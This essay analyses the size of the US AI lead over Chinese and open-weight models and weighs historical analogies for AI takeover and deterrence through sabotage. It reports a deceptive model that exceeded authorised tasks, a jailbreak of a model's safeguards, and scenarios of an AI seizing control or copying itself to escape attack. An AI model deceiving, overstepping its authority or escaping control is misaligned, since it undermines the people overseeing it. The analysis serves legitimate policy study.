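The usual way to measure a lead is to time how long a rival takes to match the leader's earlier score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. For example, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, combined the model's results in areas such as software engineering, science and mathematics into one score and found it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, a lag of 187 days, or just over six months.

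The result depends on the skill. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks and also had them break into simulated computer networks, which takes many steps in a row. GLM-5.2 ends up with three different lags:

| Test | American model that GLM-5.2 matched | Release of that model | Lag in months |
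|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 |

Scores also rise in jumps as new models come out, so a follower rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leader. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to deal with this: comparing the follower with the leading model that scored just above it, with the one that scored just below it, or with a smooth line through all the leading models' scores.

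Estimates of a developer's lead can differ by months depending on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored on average 8 points below the best closed ones on this index. Epoch AI puts the lag at four months if the open model only has to be statistically indistinguishable from an older closed model, and at six months if it has to score higher. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about 6.9 months of progress (8/14 × 12).

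News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%, "the lowest on record". These figures do not all use the same measure, since April's 2.7% was lower than October's record.

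A small percentage may only mean that the tests are too easy. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 almost equals the best American model on some tests and is far behind on others:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Repairing faults in real software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
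| Building attacks on a web browser's software | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The average gap is under 3 points on the first two tests and 37 points on the last two. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a test cannot fully measure a leader's improvement once its score is close to that limit.

A second way to measure a lead is to compare the longest tasks that each side's models can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A follower six months behind on the same path would have a horizon about a third as long, or 8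 to 9 hours. The difference in hours keeps growing even if the lag stays at six months.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) directly compares Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, with American models on one long task. The task is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable finished in six and seven of ten attempts. By METR's standard of success half the time, those two could do this 20-hour job and Kimi K3 could not. But this is only one task, and the simulated network had no defenders.

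The third measure is computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Such gaps are a poor guide to differences in model performance. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's xAI in July 2025, took about 120 times as much computing power to train as DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released five months later. The two models score less than one point apart on Epoch AI's index.

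Computing power also limits how many people can use a finished model. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in 2026 because it did not have enough computing power. Two countries with equally good models could therefore differ greatly in how much work those models do.

### How far behind China and open models are

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has varied between four and 14 months. The best open models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between countries and the gap between open and closed models overlap. These are the main estimates:

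| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | June 2026 | 6 |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking only | April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 |

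DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the leading models by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI estimated about eight months. DeepSeek has reason to understate the gap, and CAISI, as part of the US government, may have reason to overstate it, so it is reassuring that their estimates are not further apart.

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. That is longer than the gaps in Bostrom's three rocket races and much shorter than those for nuclear weapons and MIRVs. It is less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was between six and ten months in 2025, had narrowed, while Epoch AI's average for open models had grown from three months to four.

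Kimi K3 made the American lead look much smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that the model ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a comparison of text models, and cost 40% less. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, no open model had been so close to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. But when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to build attacks on 41 known flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, adds that a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

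The gap in released models then narrowed again. On 23 October Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored at 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53 (Willison, 2026). A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

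Leads among the American companies last only weeks. The top score on Epoch AI's index passed from Google to OpenAI in December 2025, back to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. The differences were smaller than the index's margin of error.

### What shortens a lead

Knowing that something is possible helps a rival decide what to work on. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI published little about the training, but DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, a little over four months later, using perhaps a tenth of the computing power by Epoch AI's rough estimate. Academics likewise came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

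The details spread through published ideas and through staff changing jobs. Epoch AI doubts that either helps followers much more than leaders, because leaders also read their rivals' papers and hire their employees. Leaders can also pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, helps followers more. The follower asks the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, nevertheless thought Kimi K3 was too good for distillation to explain.

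Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's computing power go several times further, though not ten times. If it went four times as far, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would shrink to 2.5-fold. The method works less well for small models. After training on R1's outputs, a model with 32 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each step) scored 72.6% on a mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. A model with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

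Copying also takes time. Even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving its models. This helps explain why Chinese companies have stayed a few months behind.

### What may lengthen a lead

American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls and weaker domestic chips hold Chinese companies back. Epoch AI therefore thought in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but was less sure about the longer term. Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient in AI, and says China has stayed close because of talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation. Anthropic has an interest in these controls because they restrict its competitors, but Tang Jie of Z.ai, who has no such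 interest, has also said that the gap may be widening.

Secrecy could also help the leader, because competitors cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use. But the leader would have to give up sales while still paying research costs, which Epoch AI names as the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable.

AI that does AI research might matter most. A company with better models and more chips can use more and better automated researchers to develop its next model. In April, Epoch AI thought the gains so far were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. By November, METR reported that models usually matched or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. If these gains go mainly to the leader, the capability gap could widen even if the gap in computing power stays the same, but if rivals get the same help six months later,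 the lead in time won't necessarily grow.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All the lags above compare models that evaluators could use. In the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one commenter put the gap at under two months because Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Another replied that Anthropic already had a much stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, and put the true gap at about six months.

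A later test supports the same conclusion. Willison quotes an Anthropic study in which Mythos Preview completed a difficult type of attack in 6% of trials and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 did so in 4%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. Anthropic published the study at the end of September, less than six months after it announced Mythos Preview in April. The lag is seven or eight months if counted from February.

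Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the measured lead could be too large or too small. Epoch AI expects its figures to understate the gap between open and closed models, partly because leading companies do not always release their best work and open models tend to do worse on private tests.

### What the leaders did with their position

Leading AI developers have mostly sold access to their models. In October, Anthropic charged twice as much for Opus 5.5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so even a small lead seems to be worth a lot of money. The sales help pay for the next model, but they also let rivals train on the models' outputs. The companies have accepted a shorter lead in exchange for revenue, much as Christiano expected innovators to do.

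The followers often release their model weights for free. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max in May 2026 but decided in July to release those of its successor. Willison relays a suggestion that a speech by President Xi Jinping in favour of openness influenced the company. A follower has less to lose by releasing weights, since the leader learns little from a weaker model. Free weights also attract users who might otherwise pay an American company.

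Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking. The company lost sales, but it kept the model's outputs away from most would-be copiers and could still use the model internally, so caution partly served its own interests. Not all such limits were voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on Mythos and its sister model Fable after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and exposed Mythos's hacking abilities. The government also told OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at first.

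OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

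The decision left GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's best model on sale in October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on Artificial Analysis's index. The harm to OpenAI was limited, because it was already selling the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The delay may have helped OpenAI in the long run, since a model that deceives its users would have been a worse product and could have damaged the company's reputation. OpenAI gave up about a month of sales, which is weak evidence about whether it would give up a lead it could not regain.

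Anthropic's Glasswing programme uses AI to find flaws in other people's software and reports them to the maintainers. The NSA, by contrast, kept the flaw behind EternalBlue to itself for more than five years. A company cannot lawfully use such flaws as weapons, so Anthropic probably loses little by reporting them. It may well come out ahead, since it gains goodwill and publicly demonstrates what its models can do. A state would give up much more by reporting the same flaws.

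Finding flaws has proved easier than getting them repaired. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. If open models can find the same flaws four to seven months later, attackers will be able to use any that maintainers have not repaired by then.

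## Arguments from past conquests and wars to AI

The current American lead in AI, mostly four to eight months, is a poor guide to how much a lead would matter if AI became far more capable than people. Several writers have turned to history to predict that. Some point to small forces that conquered empires, or to a modern army that destroyed a less modern one within days. Others expect the leader's rivals to stop it before it can win.

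### A few hundred men against an empire

Christiano argued that a small leader can prevail over everyone else only if it is better by about the same factor as they are bigger. Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century are counterexamples. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he describes three commanders who beat much larger opponents with weapons that were better but, in his view, not overwhelmingly so.

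| Commander | Began | European force | Opponent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | 1519 | About 500 at first | Aztec Empire, several million people | Capital fell in August 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 1532 | 168 at first | Inca Empire, which was larger | Last Inca resistance ended in 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | 1506 | Usually about 1,000 | Ports around the Indian Ocean | Took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515 |

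Kokotajlo credits Albuquerque with completing his plan by 1513. This overstates Albuquerque's progress, because in that year he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and he did not yet firmly control Hormuz.

Cortés and Pizarro each captured the emperor he faced early on. Cortés seized Moctezuma in his palace and ruled the capital, Tenochtitlán, through him until an uprising in mid-1520 drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Pizarro promised the Inca emperor Atahualpa a peaceful meeting and ambushed him there.

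The Spaniards had a lot of local help. Kokotajlo's own figures for the final siege of Tenochtitlán are about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors. The historian Matthew Restall puts the Spanish share of the attackers below 1% in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Most of the others were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many had been subjects of the empire.

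Restall also disputes how quickly the Spaniards won. When the city surrendered, they were far from controlling Mexico, and they and their allies fought for another 26 years. His *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* rejects the idea that a few Spaniards quickly brought down great empires.

When a reader in Grace's group raised the point about local allies, Kokotajlo answered, "So would an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly any mental work that people can). He imagines a war between human factions in which an AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next fight.

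A force of 500 men that doubles after every victory has 128,000 after eight. If it has a 95% chance of winning each fight, it wins all eight about two times in three, compared with about one time in six if the chance is 80%. Its advantage can therefore be small, but it has to be reliable. A defeat can also shrink the force. In late June 1521, the defenders of Tenochtitlán killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, and tens of thousands of the Spaniards' allies went home. They returned in July, when the defenders were retreating.

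Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, thought that disease explained the conquests of the Americas better than weapons or cunning. Smallpox had killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett cited estimates that Old World diseases eventually killed 90 to 95% of the native population.

Kokotajlo replied that even a 90% population loss would have cut the odds against the Spaniards only from about 10,000:1 to 1,000:1. Barnett objected that a state that loses so many people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than its population. Kokotajlo added the words "in times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion, but withdrew them after reading three long history books.

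The timing gives each of them some support. Cortés captured the emperor and formed his main alliance without the help of smallpox, which reached Tenochtitlán only in the autumn of 1520. But by then he had also lost the city, and when he besieged it the following year, the defenders were suffering from smallpox and starvation.

Disease did not help Albuquerque. At Malacca he had about 1,500 Portuguese soldiers and 800 auxiliaries against perhaps 20,000 defenders, who had plenty of guns. But he wanted ports rather than whole empires. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans dominated the sea by default, because the strong Asian states cared mainly about land. His article *Myths of military revolution* argues that new military methods were insignificant in European expansion before the Industrial Revolution. It gives more weight to local allies and, above all, to the Europeans'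 deference to powerful states they could not beat.

Other historians think the weapons mattered more. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post quotes the military historian Bret Devereaux, who thinks that any one of steel, horses or disciplined infantry would probably have given almost any Old World farming society an overwhelming advantage in the Americas. He describes Native American armies as thousands of years behind in military technology. If he is right, the conquest of Mexico is an example of a huge technological lead and offers little evidence about small ones. Kokotajlo answers that the Spaniards came close to annihilation several times and that many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

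Kokotajlo underestimated how often the conquistadors failed. In 1517 Maya warriors drove a Spanish expedition out of Yucatán with heavy losses. Portugal and the Habsburgs sent many men to North Africa and spent heavily there for little return, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*. Times Higher Education's review of the book adds that European armies lost to the Ottomans more often than they won. The same countries, with similar weapons, did very well in some places and badly in others.

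Like Cortés, an advanced AI might start with few resources and offer each side in a local conflict something that side wanted. But the leading AI would probably face rival systems only months behind it, whereas the Aztecs had no Spanish advisers. Its enemies could also bomb the data centers it ran in, unless it had already copied itself widely, while Cortés's home country was safe across an ocean.

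Kokotajlo's conclusion depends more on the premise that a newcomer can recruit strong allies and later dominate them than on the size of the technological lead. The conquests show that this is possible, which supports his main point that a conqueror does not need to start out stronger than everyone else combined. They do not show that it is likely, because there are only three successes, and two were against societies that had never met Europeans before.

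### The Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, bases his argument on a much larger technological lead. He argued in 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as writing that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't."

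His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, which he uses to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years can do. In the short ground campaign, the American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. The coalition had 292 deaths, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. The coalition had stealth aircraft, guided bombs, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

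Aschenbrenner then supposes that superintelligence compresses a century of military progress into less than ten years. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of progress at the usual speed. This argument has the same weakness as Kokotajlo's 2019 calculation, because a leader does not automatically stay the same number of years ahead when progress speeds up. A six-month lead, roughly what the Americans have now, would match the gap of 1991 only if progress ran 40 to 60 times as fast as usual and the rival stayed six months behind. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

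A better design also has to be turned into a working weapon. The F-117 took seven years to go from prototype contract to service. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories and weapons much faster than that. He may be right, but the Gulf War is not evidence for it, because the coalition had spent many years building its forces before the war.

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives reasons to expect delays. The US Navy cancelled its electromagnetic rail gun in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million, partly because the barrels wore out quickly and the ships could not supply enough power. The article accepts that software can change faster than hardware, but says military testing and certification still slow it down. It also argues that people overestimate a technology's short-run effects and underestimate its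 long-run ones, so past delays are not a reason to dismiss Aschenbrenner's prediction altogether.

The article also warns against the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that one new weapon will settle a competition permanently. In 1971 the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, called MIRV the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. Within a few years, the Soviet Union had MIRVs too, on missiles that could carry more warheads than the American ones. Aschenbrenner could reply that a state with superintelligence would have its next weapon ready before its rival had countered the first.

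Superior technology may also win battles without achieving political aims. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* cites the insurgency in Iraq after the quick American victory of 2003 as evidence of this. The wars of 1991 and 2003 together suggest that a technological lead of this size is enough to reverse an invasion but not to govern the defeated country. Aschenbrenner expects robot police and mass surveillance to make control much easier. He may be right, but that is a separate prediction about AI, and the Gulf War is not evidence for it.

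The biggest difference between Iraq and a great power is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave its rivals at its mercy. The Gulf War is at most an example of subnuclear dominance.

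Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence by finding hidden submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and shooting down any missiles the enemy still launched. This would have to work almost perfectly, because disabling 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, about the size of China's, would leave 30. His claim that the leader would have a decisive advantage over every rival therefore depends on AI doing something that has no historical precedent.

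### Sabotage as deterrence

Rivals might not wait to find out whether a leader could disarm them. In a joint paper, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predict that states would sabotage any project that seemed close to a strategic monopoly. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

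A rival would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt a model during training, which would be hard to prove because training often gives disappointing results anyway. If that failed, it could openly hack the computers, cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader could not prevent all this. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles, and underground ones would take three to five times as long to build. A state that understood its position would therefore not try for a monopoly.

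States have attacked weapons programmes, but usually those of weaker countries. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three target countries had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and it never attacked the Soviet programme, even while it alone had the bomb. Covert sabotage has been less risky, but Stuxnet probably delayed Iran by only some months. This record makes covert sabotage between great powers quite plausible and missile strikes much less so, though no government in these cases faced a rival that might soon be able to disarm it completely.

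MAIM also requires more judgement than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power has to threaten retaliation for an attack that nobody could miss, whereas a state trying to stop a superintelligence has to act on a forecast, before anything has happened.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the argument into three premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the previous ones hold. For simplicity, he assumes the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur.

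| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But his second premise already includes a six-month delay, so by his numbers the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. The other 17 percentage points are the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which could start a major war.

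These figures are rough guesses, and small changes in them noticeably affect the result. Raising the probability of every premise by ten percentage points would increase the 25% to 39%, and lowering each by ten points would reduce it to 15%.

Delaney gives several reasons why China might not attack. It might fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying American work or stealing a finished model. It might also struggle to decide when to act, since the United States could expand its data centres in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Delaney answers this last objection by pointing out that NATO has never announced exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for its members to shoot it down, and Russia is still cautious. China could also start with small acts of sabotage, which would show the Americans where its limits were.

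If China attacked, the United States might think China was bluffing about escalating further, or might move its AI training into hardened or scattered data centres. But the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and China might agree to slow its own AI development in return.

The argument depends on a rival recognising the danger in time and fearing it more than war. This is less likely while leads are as small as they are now, because a country that is six months behind and catching up has little reason to start a war. If the gap began to widen quickly, the follower would be in the position of Fearon's declining state, which has a reason to attack before it becomes weaker.

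Hendrycks and colleagues both predict MAIM and recommend it. They want governments to place data centres far from cities, agree on which projects count as dangerous, and allow inspections. Delaney points out that the prediction could be correct even if the recommendation is bad. Someone who thinks nuclear war is the greatest danger might want to avoid MAIM, while someone who thinks AI will be nearly impossible to control without a long pause might welcome it.

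### A race that defeats itself

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence assume that the first state to develop it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they are reasons not to race.

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent permanently has a strong reason to attack first. It might not attack if it did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. The leader could try to hide the project, but the project would need too much electricity, equipment and staff to stay secret. The rival might also hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time for safety. Stealing secrets would not make the race safer either. Successful theft would end the leader's advantage, and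 a rival that could not steal the research would have more reason to attack.

Winning would itself be dangerous, because an AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require extremely fast progress, leaving the least time to work out how to control the system.

They therefore think governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, both states get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table seems to have these last two numbers the wrong way round, since otherwise holding back would always be best and there would be no dilemma.)

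Suppose a state thinks there is a probability p that the other will hold back. Holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so very little trust is enough. But this depends on the value of winning alone:

| Value of being the only one to race | Trust needed for holding back to be better |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
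| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | Holding back is never better |

Supporters of a race would probably choose a much higher number than 2. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which might lead to an "eternal 1991". Anyone who thinks this outcome is good, and that the leader is likely to avoid both war and loss of control, might value winning above 10. The situation would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore depends on the premise that winning is worth less than mutual restraint. Their arguments about war and loss of control support this premise but do not prove it.

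Even when holding back is the better choice, each state must be able to check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. This seems doubtful at present, since the leading companies develop their most advanced models to sell to ordinary customers. Delaney, by contrast, describes AI infrastructure as closely tied to a country's economic and military power.

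The early nuclear race supports only part of their argument. Soviet spies got the Manhattan Project's secrets, and the two countries failed to agree on international control. But the Soviet Union did not attack the United States to stop it from building the bomb, and could not have done so. A superintelligence project would probably be easier to discover in time, and today's rivals have missiles that could reach it.

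Katzke and Futerman also warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence could take power at home, so an American victory might end American democracy. The Spanish crown had a milder version of this problem. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and when the governor of Cuba sent a larger force to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. In Peru, rebels led by Pizarro's half-brother Gonzalo killed the king's viceroy in 1546. The crown defeated them two years later, partly because both sides had the same kinds of weapons. A government would have no comparable weapon against its own officials or contractors if they controlled a superintelligence.
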